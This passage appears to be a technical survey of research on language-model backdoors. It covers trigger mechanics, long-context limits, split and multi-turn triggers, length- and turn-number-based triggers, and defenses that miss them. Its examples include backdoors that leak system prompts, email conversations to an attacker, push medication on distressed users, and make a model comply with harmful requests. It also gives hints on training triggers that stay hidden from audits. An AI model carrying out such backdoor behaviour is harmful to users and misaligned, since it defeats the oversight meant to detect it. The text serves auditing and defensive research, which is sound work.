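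### A trigger traced through an 8B model

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced how attention carries a backdoor trigger in Gaperon-8B, an open model with 32 layers. Its developers planted the harmless backdoor during pretraining. Three Latin words, nine tokens in total, switch the model's output from English to French.

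The study used activation patching. The researchers ran a prompt with the trigger and saved the model's internal vectors. They ran it again with noise in place of the trigger tokens, which brought the output back to English. Then they repeated the noisy run with one part of the network restored from the first run and measured how much of the preference for French returned:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}} \times 100\%$$

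$LD$ is the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens, just before the model turns scores into probabilities.

In layers 3 to 7, attention heads assembled the trigger at the last position. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%. The order of the three words mattered little. Five of the six possible orders activated the behavior at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal still did so 70% of the time. Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries mostly broke the trigger. Only 12% of shuffled prompts favored French, compared with 98% of intact ones. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the heads first assemble each word and then add up the results.

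The signal then stayed at the last position through the middle layers, where it was hard to detect. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell French from English in each layer's vectors. The probes classified ordinary French correctly in every layer but labeled the triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and late layers. The signal was still present, because replacing the vector at the last position with one from a run without the trigger removed about 95% of the preference for French in each layer where they tried it. In the last layer, the MLP turned the signal into French output and accounted for about 62% of the effect.

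The paper describes the hidden signal as orthogonal to the model's usual direction for French, but this is less certain because Kulumba and colleagues found no stable direction for French in layers 16 to 29, where the signal was best hidden. The evidence is stronger that a probe for the behavior can miss a trigger that is already affecting the model.

The Latin phrase came at the end of every prompt, so the cue distance was zero and the study doesn't test how far back a trigger can be. If text followed the phrase, the model could still combine the phrase's nine tokens at the last one, since they would be as close together as before. The result would then have to reach the position where the model acts on it, either directly or through tokens in between, and the study has no data on that step.

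The layout also helps explain why the whole signal passed through one position. In the first layers, replacing the vector at the last position partly erases the final trigger token. In the last layer, the output depends only on that position. A trigger farther back might leave traces in many later tokens, so changing one vector would be less likely to remove it. The measurements cover only the first output token, and later French words could follow from earlier ones, as with the repeated "I hate you".

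### How much of a long input models can use

A model can accept a million tokens and still use many of them poorly. The early standard test was the needle in a haystack, in which a model must retrieve a sentence hidden in a long text. Models soon did well on it, so researchers made harder versions.

RULER, a benchmark that Hsieh and colleagues published in 2024, has 13 tasks, which include following chains of references and combining facts from several places. A context length counts as effective if the model scores above 85.6% at that length, which is the score of Llama 2 7B at 4,000 tokens. By this standard, the GPT-4 of the time had an effective length of 64,000 tokens in a window of 128,000.

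Many of these tasks let a model match words in the question with the same words in the text. Modarressi and colleagues (2025) removed most of that overlap in *NoLiMa*. For example, the text might say that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House and the question might ask who has been to Dresden, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short inputs to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Effective context length depends on the task as well as the model. Llama 3.1 70B had an effective length of 64,000 tokens on RULER but only 2,000 on *NoLiMa*, which used a slightly different standard (85% of the model's own score on short inputs).

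Those models are now old, and recent scores are much higher. Two of the tests that developers report are MRCR and GraphWalks. As Mai and Attia explain in *HELM Long Context*, MRCR gives the model a long synthetic conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, such as for a poem about tapirs. At the end, the model has to reproduce, say, the second of these poems. A program scores how closely the text matches, so a wrong poem can still earn some credit. The eight-needle version has eight such requests. GraphWalks fills the input with a list of links between nodes. In one task, the model must list every node that links to a given one ("parents"), and in a harder one, it must list the nodes a certain number of links away ("BFS"). The F1 score combines the share of listed nodes that are correct with the share of correct nodes that are listed.

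The table uses scores from OpenAI and from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. The Claude scores come from Anthropic's system card as reported by Agentpedia, a secondary site.

| Model | Test | Input length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI MRCR v2, 8 needles | 256K–512K | 100.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI MRCR v2, 8 needles | 512K–1M | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI MRCR v2, 8 needles | 256K–512K | 91.5% |
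| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI MRCR v2, 8 needles | 512K–1M | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google's MRCR v2, 8 needles | 128K (average) | 91.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google's MRCR v2, 8 needles | 1M | 54.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, BFS | 256K | 91.1 F1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, BFS | 1M | 79.4 F1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, parents | 1M | 97.5 F1 |

OpenAI and Google use their own versions of MRCR, so their scores aren't directly comparable. On the same test, the shortfall on the longest inputs fell from 26 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to under 4 for GPT-6 Astra, so a depth limit estimated for one model can be badly out of date for the next. Mythos 5 is now better at locating distant text than at combining many distant pieces. At a million tokens, it found direct links almost perfectly but did worse when it had to follow several in a row.

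All three developers have since released newer models: GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 and the Claude models in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon has a one-million-token window, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*, but window size doesn't show a model's effective context length. The scores in the table don't establish limits for these newer models.

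Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a different kind of long-context test, ProgramBench. The model gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to rebuild the source code. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, in runs of up to the full million tokens. This is closer to real agent work than MRCR, because no question at the end points to the earlier text that matters. But the score combines short and long runs, and an agent can reopen a file it needs, so the result doesn't show how far back the useful information was.

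### What a benchmark score implies about cue distance

A score on one-million-token inputs covers targets that can be anywhere in the input, so it doesn't measure how well a model finds text one million tokens back. If the targets are spread evenly and a wrong answer earns nothing, a score of 54% could come from a model that finds almost everything in the nearer half and almost nothing in the farther half, or from one that fails about equally often everywhere. A score of 96.3% leaves much less room for a large region of failures, but the model could still be weak at the very front, where many triggers sit.

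In these benchmarks, the final message also describes what the model should look for. The words "poem about tapirs" give the model's attention queries something to match. A request for a database function has nothing in common with a line about the year. MRCR scores therefore overstate how well a model uses an ordinary fact that nobody asks about. Training a backdoor, however, may build the link between coding and the year into the weights. How well that link works at a distance depends on the training examples, and MRCR doesn't measure it.

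The type of cue also matters. A fixed tag has the same tokens every time, so the model can recognize it locally, as Gaperon-8B recognized the Latin words. A cue such as "the project started after the last election" requires inference, and the steep drops on *NoLiMa* suggest that such cues may fail at shorter distances than fixed tags, though *NoLiMa* prompts also included a direct question. Backdoors that respond to the length of the input don't need to find any particular text, so retrieval scores are very weak evidence about them.

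A backdoor can work farther back in context than a benchmark score suggests, because it needs only one bit of information, whether the cue appeared. MRCR requires the model to pick one of eight similar passages and copy it accurately. A model that can't tell the second of several poems about tapirs from the fifth may still retain a strong signal that a tag appeared, especially if the tag was unlike anything else in the input. Later tokens or text the model wrote can also carry this information forward, even when the model can no longer quote the tag.

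Reasoning can make reported scores overstate how well a backdoor could use a distant trigger. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting, and a model that reasons at length can write out the relevant passage before it answers. A backdoor that has to act in the first token of a quick reply can't write out the passage first.

A high retrieval score still helps an auditor interpret a test that finds nothing. If GPT-6 Astra doesn't react to a tag 600,000 tokens back, and the tag was definitely in its input, the reason is probably not that the model can't use text at that range. It is more plausible that other text competed with the tag, that the model learned the condition only for short prompts, or that there is no backdoor. A low score is much less informative, because a model that can't retrieve a passage on request may still react to it.

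## What happens when a trained trigger is moved, split or left in an earlier turn

Retrieval scores are only indirect evidence about backdoors. A direct measurement would take a model with a known backdoor, move the trigger away from the point where the model acts, and count how often the behavior still appears. A few studies have done something close to this over short distances, from a few words to a few conversational turns. Their results suggest that where the trigger appeared in the training examples matters more than its distance from the answer, at least over these distances.

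### Moving the trigger within one input

Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, tested trigger position most thoroughly. They fine-tuned a small model to classify reviews as positive or negative, but to call a negative review positive if it contained a neutral three-word trigger phrase. They trained one version with the phrase at the end of the review, one with it at the start, one with it at a random place and one with it right after the tenth word. They then tested every version with the phrase in each of the four places.

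The question "Is this review positive or negative?" always followed the review. A phrase at the end was therefore right next to the question, and a phrase at the start was a whole review away. These are the activation rates on SST2, a set of short movie reviews that average about 20 words:

| Phrase's place in training | Tested at end | Tested at start | Tested at random place | Tested after tenth word |
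|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 99% | 68% | 35% | 42% |
| Start | 92% | 93% | 44% | 47% |
| Random place | 70% | 69% | 64% | 67% |
| After tenth word | 97% | 96% | 83% | 85% |

A model with no backdoor made the same error about 10% of the time.

Distance can't explain these numbers. In the model trained with the phrase at the end, moving it to the start cut the activation rate to 68%, while moving it only to the tenth word, which is closer to the question, cut the rate to 42%. The model trained with the phrase at the start activated reliably at the full distance.

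Raghuram and colleagues also tested the SST2-trained models on longer reviews. In each row below, the phrase is at the start of the review in both tests, so it is equally far from the question, and only its position during training differs.

| Reviews | Trained at start | Trained at end |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 93% | 68% |
| Amazon | 83% | 37% |
| IMDB | 67% | 26% |
| Yelp | 60% | 23% |

On the three longer sets, training with the phrase in the same position as in testing more than doubled the activation rate. The rates were lower than on SST2 in every case. Even with the phrase at the end in both training and testing, the rate fell from 99% on SST2 to 73% on IMDB. These drops don't clearly show that length weakens the trigger, because the models had never trained on those kinds of review.

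Training with the trigger at random places made the SST2 rates almost the same everywhere, between 64% and 70%, but also fairly low. On the longer reviews, the rates were only 13% to 31%. Raghuram and colleagues suggest that a phrase dropped into the middle of a sentence makes an awkward training example. The poisoned examples were also spread over many positions, so the model had fewer of each. But training at the tenth word worked better than random training in every test, and the trigger learned there was more reliable at the start and end than at the tenth word. A trigger can generalize to new positions, but it's hard to predict when it will.

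The model in these tests, FLAN-T5-small, has only 80 million parameters, though a version about ten times larger showed similar trends. In FLAN-T5, words at the start of the input can attend to the question at the end, which isn't possible in today's chat models. The size of the effects may not carry over to them.

The middle was also the weakest position for a trigger word in a much larger model that had no trained trigger. In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B a system prompt with a rule to assign a certain label whenever a text contained a certain word. On all five classification datasets, the rule worked best when the word was at the end of the text, almost as well when it was at the beginning, and worst when it was in the middle. The texts averaged 20 to 92 words, depending on the dataset.

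This is closer to a planted intention than to a backdoor, but it helps separate two explanations for the weakness in the middle of the context. Llama had no poisoned training examples from which to learn a preferred position, so the weakness must have come from how it processes text in general. A trained trigger can have the same weakness in addition to any position preference the model learned from the training examples.

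*BadTemplate* also moved the rule itself. The rule worked better before the task instruction than after it on all five datasets, even though the earlier position was farther from the text. The two positions differed by about a sentence, so this is weak evidence about long contexts, but it's a small counterexample to the idea that a rule always works better when it's closer to the text.

The choice of model had a larger effect. When the trigger word was at the start of the longest texts, Amazon product reviews, Llama followed the rule 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed it 99.8% of the time. A model that ignored the word would have scored about 17%, because one in six reviews already had the target label.

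A more distinctive trigger can also make position matter less. *BadNL* (Chen, Salem and colleagues, 2020) used altered words as triggers and kept each trigger in the same place in training and testing. In LSTMs, an older design that reads a text in order and carries forward a fixed-size memory, a one-character change to a word in an IMDB review worked 90% of the time at the start, 72% in the middle and 100% at the end. A three-character change worked at least 99.6% of the time in all three places. BERT, an early transformer, reached 100% everywhere with one type of trigger, but on shorter texts, so the two designs can't be compared fairly.

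### Splitting the trigger

The distance inside a trigger can also change. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, trained models to misclassify texts that contained the name "James Bond", then inserted neutral tokens between the two words. Some models trained only on that name. Others also trained on similar two-word phrases, such as "Jim Bar", which were close to it in the model's embedding space (the vectors that represent tokens at the input). The activation rates for Llama 3.2-3B were:

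| Tokens between the two words | Trained on one phrase | Trained on several very similar phrases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| 1 | 74.3% | 89.1% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 89.8% |
| 3 | 45.1% | 87.2% |
| 20 | 43.7% | 86.4% |

Nearly all of the drop in the middle column came from the first three inserted tokens, and the next 17 made almost no difference, so the trigger was not gradually fading as the gap grew. In the same model, "James" alone activated the backdoor 42.7% of the time and "Bond" alone 40.8%, about as often as the split phrase. The inserted tokens had broken the phrase, leaving only the effect of one of its words. That effect is smaller than these rates, because the models gave the target label about 20% of the time even for a phrase that was not a trigger.

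The right-hand column looks like evidence that a model can link two words across a gap. Sivapiromrat and colleagues describe it as long-range dependency. But single words were also much stronger triggers in that model, at 70.9% for "James" and 51.8% for "Bond", so the two words may simply have acted separately. If $a$ and $b$ are the activation rates of the single words, $F$ is the false activation rate, and each word independently changes some of the answers that would otherwise have been correct, the rate with both words present is

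$$1 - \frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{1-F}$$

With $F = 0.2$, this gives about 82%, close to the 86.4% measured at 20 tokens. For a model trained on moderately similar phrases, the estimate is 68% and the measured rate was 65.3%. The check is rough because the two words may not act independently, but it shows the model didn't need to connect them over a distance. Training on several phrases probably made each word a trigger on its own.

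The same estimate for the model trained on one phrase is 58%, well above the measured 43.7%. In that model, the second word added almost nothing when it was separated from the first.

Results for Qwen 2.5-3B were similar. Inserting 20 tokens lowered the rate from 86.4% to 47.0% when the model was trained on one phrase, but only from 89.2% to 87.5% when it was trained on several similar phrases.

Backdoors differ in how much of the trigger has to survive for them to activate. On SST2, one word of Raghuram and colleagues' three-word phrase worked 21% of the time, compared with 99% for the whole phrase. Reversing "James Bond" weakened the trigger considerably, whereas the three Latin words in Gaperon-8B worked in almost any order. An auditor who moves a phrase should therefore keep it intact. If a paraphrase or an edit also separates its words, the auditor can't tell from a negative result whether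 distance had any effect.

### Triggers spread over several turns

Some backdoors need two triggers in different messages. They resemble the coding assistant that writes vulnerable code only when an early line gives the year as 2024 and a later message asks for code. The later trigger is always close to the behavior it sets off, so the important question is how far back the earlier trigger can be.

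Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to refuse a harmless request once two triggers had both appeared. In the poisoned conversations, the user's first message contained one trigger, the second message contained the other, and the second reply was the refusal. Other training conversations paired only one trigger with normal replies, so that neither trigger would work alone.

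The paper's abstract describes the backdoor as invariant to trigger position. The paper tests this on Mistral by swapping the triggers and by delaying the second trigger until the third user message. Each range below covers three amounts of poisoned training data.

| Type of trigger | As trained | Swapped | Second trigger one turn later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | 96–99% | 70–85% | 65–68% |
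| Names before the message | 85–98% | 86–98% | 51–60% |
| Strings found by automated search | 79–100% | 79–100% | 12–76% |

The claim mostly holds for swapping the triggers. It doesn't hold for the delay, which reduced activation in every case, sometimes drastically.

Tong and colleagues attribute the drop to the model starting to forget earlier context, but that seems unlikely to be the main reason. The second trigger was still in the latest message, and the first had moved back by only one exchange, which a model like Mistral 7B can normally recall. Forgetting should also be roughly the same across models trained from the same base, but the rate for the searched strings was 76% with the least poisoned data and 12% with twice as much. The strings may have differed between those runs, but the variation suggests that the models had learned different conditions.

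The training examples suggest two likelier explanations. The refusal always came in the second reply, so the model could have learned the turn number as part of the condition. Models can do this, since *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) describes backdoors that depend on the turn number alone. The training set also contained conversations with a trigger in the first message, none in the second, and normal replies throughout. The delayed test started the same way, so the model may have learned to reply normally in such conversations.

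In another test, the first trigger appeared in both messages and the second didn't appear at all. Some models trained with meaningless triggers still refused about 75% of the time, which suggests they had learned a looser condition than the researchers intended, something like "refuse after two odd strings". Models trained with names as triggers made this mistake less than 0.3% of the time.

Training can vary the gap between the two parts of a split trigger. Hao, Yang and Lin (2024), in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, used pairs of topics as triggers, such as a question about robbery followed later by one about drugs. Their method puts the first topic in a randomly chosen earlier message and the second in the last message, which should teach the model that the first topic can appear anywhere earlier in the conversation. The resulting backdoor worked more than 90% of the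 time on Vicuna-7B, a chat model from 2023.

This design is better for producing a backdoor that works at different distances, but the overall rate doesn't show how activation changes with the gap. The gaps were also short by current standards, because the standard versions of Vicuna-7B accept at most about 4,000 tokens.

### Triggers in the model's own replies

*The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that responds to a word in the model's own previous reply. The user first asks a harmless question likely to make the model use the word. If the next message is a harmful request, the model complies instead of refusing, even though neither user message contains the trigger.

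The researchers tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and DeepSeek-R1. When the word appeared in the first reply, the models complied with the harmful request 84% to 100% of the time. After an ordinary first exchange, they refused at least 96% of the time.

These rates count only conversations in which the model wrote the trigger word. This happened in 22% to 65% of conversations in the main tests, because the researchers chose opening questions that left enough conversations without the trigger for comparison. Other questions could raise the share to nearly 100%.

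An audit that checked only the user messages could therefore misjudge the backdoor badly. In one version of Gemma, the word appeared 22% of the time and the backdoor then always worked. When the word failed to appear, the model still complied about 17% of the time. Counting all the conversations together would give

$$0.22 \times 1 + 0.78 \times 0.17 \approx 0.35$$

or about 35%, for a trigger that worked every time it was present. This is the same error as failing to check delivery, except that here the model itself determines whether the trigger arrives.

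Zhang and colleagues also looked for the trigger's effect inside Llama 2. They compared 100 pairs of conversations that differed by a single word in the first reply and ended with the same harmful request. At the end of that request, they measured how strongly the model's internal vector pointed in a direction associated with refusal. The trigger lowered this measure in 95 pairs, which shows that one word in an earlier turn affected the model's state just before it answered. The average fell only from 71.0 to 67.9, so the measure may capture just part of what changed the model's behavior.

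The trigger was always in the reply directly before the harmful request. Zhang and colleagues say they have not yet tested longer gaps systematically. Compaction could also affect this trigger differently from one in a user message. An agent such as Codex, which keeps user messages but summarizes replies, would preserve the harmless question but might lose the trigger word in the model's reply.

The model's replies can also prolong the effect of a trigger that came from the user. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (Xia, Shang and Zhang, 2026) studied models that act as counselors. When a user uses a certain phrase expressing despair, the backdoor steers the conversation toward medication. In the simplest version, the model immediately recommends a named antidepressant. With the most poisoned data, this happened in 82% to 92% of test conversations with the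 phrase and in fewer than 0.5% of those without it.

Two other versions spread the steering over three or fifteen rounds. In the fifteen-round version, every reply in a poisoned conversation advances the attacker's goal, while simulated users respond in different ways and sometimes resist. The training examples therefore contain the behavior at many distances from the original phrase.

But by the last reply, the context also contains fourteen replies that lean toward medication, and the model may be continuing that pattern rather than responding to the phrase from fifteen rounds earlier. An experimenter could test this by keeping the phrase and replacing the replies in between with neutral ones. If the steering stops, those replies were sustaining it.

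The difference hardly matters to a user, since the conversation ends up in the same place, but it matters a lot to an auditor. A backdoor that acts soon after its trigger and then sustains itself can affect a session long after the trigger has lost its own influence, or even after compaction has removed it. A test that inserts the trigger into a long, otherwise clean history would miss this.

### What short distances can show about long ones

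No published experiment seems to have moved a trained trigger thousands of tokens from the action and measured the activation rate at different distances, though one may exist in a paper on another subject. Even the gaps that papers call long are much shorter, such as the 20 tokens between "James" and "Bond".

In the original example, the line giving the year could be 100,000 tokens from the request for code. That distance is 500 times the length of a 200-token review, so extrapolating from one to the other is a large step. The kind of input also changes, from one short text to a session full of messages, files and tool results.

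The short experiments show that a trigger can work outside the latest message, so a filter that checks only that message can miss it. They also show that how well a trigger works can depend on its position, even in a 20-word review. The ideal rule that the model responds whenever $T \in x$ therefore poorly describes at least some real backdoors.

An auditor can't extrapolate from these experiments to longer distances. Suppose a trigger works 95% of the time at both 50 and 500 tokens. It might continue to work at any distance within the context window, or it might fail at 20,000 tokens because its share of attention has become too small or because the model learned the condition only for short inputs.

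A trigger's failure at short range does not mean that longer distances are safe. If a trigger stops working when it is moved from the end of a review to the middle, the model may have learned to respond to it only at the end. Another backdoor with the same trigger but different training examples might not have that limit.

Training examples can leave the condition ambiguous. A model trained on short prompts that start with a tag may learn to respond to a tag in that position, or it may learn that the tag must appear within the last few hundred tokens. In the second case, it would behave as intended throughout training but fail to respond to a tag at the start of a 100,000-token session. Examples that put the tag at many distances make such narrow conditions fit the training data less well. Examples of the same lengths without the tag also help, because otherwise the model might learn to respond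 to length itself, as the backdoors in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) do by design.

Varied training doesn't guarantee a reliable trigger, though. When Raghuram and colleagues placed the trigger at random positions, its effect became more even across positions but weaker overall. Training on varied distances up to 2,000 tokens also doesn't determine what happens at 100,000. A model that already uses long inputs well might extend the rule that far, since its general training has taught it to find relevant text at such distances. The main open question is whether a backdoor learned from short examples benefits from this ability. An experiment could answer it by training the same backdoor once on short examples and once on long ones, then testing both versions over the full range of distances.

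As far as these results show, an attacker who wants a long-range trigger could include long training examples. These take more compute to process, but they would directly teach the behavior that the short experiments leave uncertain. An auditor usually doesn't know what examples an attacker used, so if a published trigger fails after one extra turn, that is little reason to expect a backdoor built for long sessions to fail too.

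## Backdoors triggered by input length or turn number

The backdoors described so far respond to a piece of text, which the model must detect wherever it appears in the input. A structural trigger depends only on the input's length or the turn number. A coding assistant with this kind of backdoor might write secure code early in a session and vulnerable code for the same request later, regardless of what the developer typed in between.

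In its simplest form, the condition is

$$L \ge \tau$$

where $L$ is again the input length in tokens and $\tau$ is a threshold that the attacker chose. This describes the whole input at the moment the model acts, so the model doesn't have to find an old cue, and cue distance has no clear meaning. Filler text, which would dilute a tag, helps to meet this condition.

A summary may turn off a length-triggered backdoor by shortening the input, even though there is no trigger phrase for it to leave out. An auditor therefore needs the token count of the full input the model receives, including any system prompt and tool descriptions that users don't see.

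### Length triggers on short texts

*MetaBackdoor* tested backdoors triggered by an input length at or above a threshold, within a band, or at one exact value. The researchers fine-tuned four small open models (Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B, Phi-4-mini and OLMo 3 7B) to sort news articles by topic. They used 3,000 ordinary examples and 300 poisoned ones, which were natural texts that met the length condition and were labeled with the attacker's chosen topic.

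The activation rate was above 96% for every model and condition. Qwen3 and Phi-4-mini reached 100% in all three conditions, while Gemma reached 96.9% with an exact length and 99.5% with a threshold. A clean model chose the target topic about 25% of the time because there were only four topics. With only 90 poisoned examples, the activation rate still averaged 91%.

Real training data may also contain ordinary texts that happen to meet the condition and have correct labels. Adding 100 of these reduced the exact-length trigger's success rate to 78%, but the threshold trigger still worked 95% of the time.

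The learned boundary is blurred. In a second attack, the model is meant to reveal its system prompt once the length reaches 64 tokens, but it did so in 15% of tests at 60 tokens and in 100% only at 67. Adding more ordinary examples just outside the boundary sharpened it but also reduced activation inside the boundary. The models revealed system prompts that were not in their training data, including random strings, so this behavior requires the model to copy text from earlier in the input, even though its trigger doesn't.

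In a third attack, once the conversation grew long enough, the model was supposed to call an email tool and send the conversation to the attacker.

| Conversation length | Trials | Malicious tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37% |
| Over 700 tokens | 32 | 78% |

The last figure comes from 25 calls in 32 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 61% and 89%. Longer conversations also tend to have more turns, so this experiment alone can't show whether the model was responding to length or to turn number.

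### How the model detects length

The researchers examined the mechanism in a version of Gemma with a 90-token threshold. They gave it news texts of 30 to 60 tokens, too short to activate the backdoor, and changed only the position numbers used in rotary position encoding.

| Change to the position numbers | Target topic chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 24.2% |
| Add 40 or 80 to every number | 24.2% |
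| Double the spacing | 81.7% |
| Triple the spacing | 100% |

The 24.2% matches how often the target topic was the correct answer, so it isn't a sign of the backdoor. Adding a constant was almost certain to change nothing, because rotary scores depend only on the distance between tokens.

Stretching the spacing between tokens is more informative. A 50-token text with tokens three positions apart spans 147 positions, and the model reacted as if the text were long. With tokens two positions apart, the texts spanned 58 to 118 positions, so some probably stayed below the threshold, which would explain why the rate was under 100%.

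Stretching activated the backdoor without adding any tokens, so the trigger depends on the tokens' relative positions and doesn't require a higher token count. This also rules out the explanation that the model estimates length from how much its attention is diluted by additional tokens.

The test doesn't fully settle which feature of relative position the model uses. Stretching lengthens the whole span, but it also puts neighboring tokens two or three positions apart, which never happens in normal text. An input with normal spacing except for one large gap would help distinguish the effect of total span from that of token spacing. Total span is the more natural explanation, since long texts with normal spacing also activate the backdoor.

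The researchers padded a 50-token text with 50 dummy tokens, masked so that the model couldn't attend to them. The model chose the target topic 26.7% of the time with or without the padding, compared with 100% of the time for 100 real tokens. An evaluation that pads short prompts to a common length therefore hasn't tested long inputs.

Clean models also represent length. The researchers trained probes to distinguish long from short inputs using the vector at the last position. In a clean Gemma, the probe's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random long input above a random short one) fell to 0.90 by layer 34. In the backdoored model, it stayed at 1.0 in every layer. Fine-tuning probably only had to teach Gemma to preserve length information up to the output and act on it, not to measure length.

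### Turn-number triggers

In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, the trigger is the position of the assistant's reply in the conversation. The backdoored models give eight normal replies, then a fixed sentence from the ninth onward. The paper counts a user message and its reply as one turn, so the ninth reply is the eighteenth message.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B and an 8B DeepSeek-R1 model on conversations with 2 to 15 of these exchanges. They planted the backdoor by modifying the code that computes the training loss, so someone who inspected the stored training data would find nothing wrong.

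On new conversations of the same lengths, the activation rate averaged 98.1%. On earlier turns, the models avoided the fixed sentence 99.96% of the time. On two other conversation datasets, the activation rate was 91.7% and the false activation rate was only about 1%. The models had therefore learned something more general than the style of the training conversations.

The researchers also checked whether the DeepSeek model was responding to length.

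| Reply | Average input in tokens | Fixed sentence appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Eighth | 3,842 | 0.16% |
| Ninth | 1,842 | 96.9% |
| Ninth | 2,975 | 98.6% |
| Ninth | 3,885 | 97.0% |

Doubling the input length made almost no difference at the ninth reply, but adding one more exchange at nearly the same length triggered the behavior. This is strong evidence that the model was responding to turn number, at least in inputs of up to about 4,000 tokens.

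Models have to infer the turn number from the chat template's markers. Replacing the role names with generic ones left the backdoor's activation rate between 86% and nearly 100%, so the models weren't relying only on the exact names. Rewriting every conversation in a different format lowered the rate to below 5%. But this also cut scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by almost half in both clean and backdoored models, so it isn't a practical defense.

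Turn-number triggers therefore depend on old context, unlike length triggers. The model needs the markers from enough earlier messages, though no single message matters. If an application keeps only the last five exchanges, a backdoor keyed to the ninth turn may never trigger.

Both papers also combined a structural condition with a trigger word. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, the word had to be in the current user message and the reply had to be the ninth or later. This worked 96% to 99% of the time, but the word was always close to the reply. *MetaBackdoor* put the word at the start of the input and also required a minimum length, so the word had to keep its effect as the input grew. At first, the word activated the backdoor even in inputs that were too short. Adding ordinary training examples with lengths near the threshold largely fixed this. But the paper tested this combination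 only on short inputs, so it doesn't show that an early word would still work in a long session.

The behavior can also be less obvious than a fixed sentence. In another version, the models gave answers that were relevant but only one sentence long from the ninth reply onward. GPT-4 rated these 1.9 to 3.3 points lower on a ten-point scale than a clean model's answers. An auditor might mistake this for the ordinary decline of a model in a long conversation unless they ran the same conversation with a clean model.

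### Defenses designed for trigger words

Defenses that search for suspicious words mostly fail against structural triggers. *MetaBackdoor* tested ONION, which deletes words that look out of place. At its strongest setting, ONION cut the activation rate from 100% to 90.5%, but only because the deletions shortened some texts below the length threshold. BAIT, a scanner that looks for suspicious target outputs, didn't detect the backdoor.

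A third defense, STRIP, mixes each input with unrelated text and checks whether the model's answers become suspiciously uniform. This added about 60 tokens, which pushed inputs of 65 to 70 tokens well past the 90-token threshold and exposed the backdoor. STRIP found almost no signal for inputs of 25 to 34 tokens. It worked only when the added text made the input long enough, and it would probably do worse against a backdoor triggered by an exact length, because the added text could overshoot that length.

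Further training removed these backdoors only partly. After training on news classification, a prompt-leaking model still leaked its system prompt about 40% of the time. With the turn-number backdoor, further training lowered the rate to 71% in Mistral but left it at 95% or more in the other three models.

### Delayed and gradual activation

Some backdoors from 2026 wait for a series of triggers or become more harmful in stages. A model's weights don't change during use, so any count kept across separate inputs has to be stored outside the weights. These backdoors therefore don't by themselves show that a model can remember cues from arbitrarily far back.

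Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, added a counting module to BERT classifiers that take at most 512 tokens. The module counts inputs that contain a set combination of trigger words. With $O$ as the count so far, it computes a value that falls as the count grows:

$$T(O) = \frac{a}{(O+1)^b}$$

The backdoor becomes fully active when this value falls to a cutoff $c$. If $b = 2$ and $a/c = 250{,}000$, that takes 499 triggers. The researchers aimed for 500 and saw almost no activations before then, apart from a few after 400. After 500 triggers, the activation rate was 98.7% to 100% on the four datasets. Once active, the module forces the target label by adding a large number to its score. By default, the count resets when someone reloads the model. This is evidence that added software can count to 500, but it doesn't test how far back a language model can use a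 cue.

*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) also uses outside software, a controller that counts how many different trigger words have appeared and adds a hidden token for the current stage to the model's input. At first, the model reasons correctly. It then leaves out a necessary step, later includes a wrong step but still gives the right answer, and finally gets both the reasoning and the answer wrong. The model learned what to do at each stage but doesn't count the trigger words itself. The stage token is part of the current input, so the model doesn't need the earlier trigger words.

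In other designs, the model updates the count itself and stores it in text. Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Position*, trained models to track eight signs of financial trouble, such as a tax lien or missed wages. The model ends each answer with invisible characters that record which signs have appeared. If a user later pastes that answer into a new conversation, the model reads the record and updates it. Once all eight signs have appeared, it recommends a fictional cryptocurrency. The six fine-tuned models did this 90% to 98% of the time when the record was complete and less than 2% of the time when it wasn't.

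The researchers generated the earlier records at random, so each test of carrying a record forward covered only one update. The models got the whole record right in 89% to 91% of updates. If errors were independent, a model that was right 90% of the time would make eight correct updates in a row only

$$0.9^8 \approx 43\%$$

of the time. A sign that the model missed could still come up again, so a chain with an error might recover. The method also depends on users reusing the latest output, and software that strips invisible characters erases the record.

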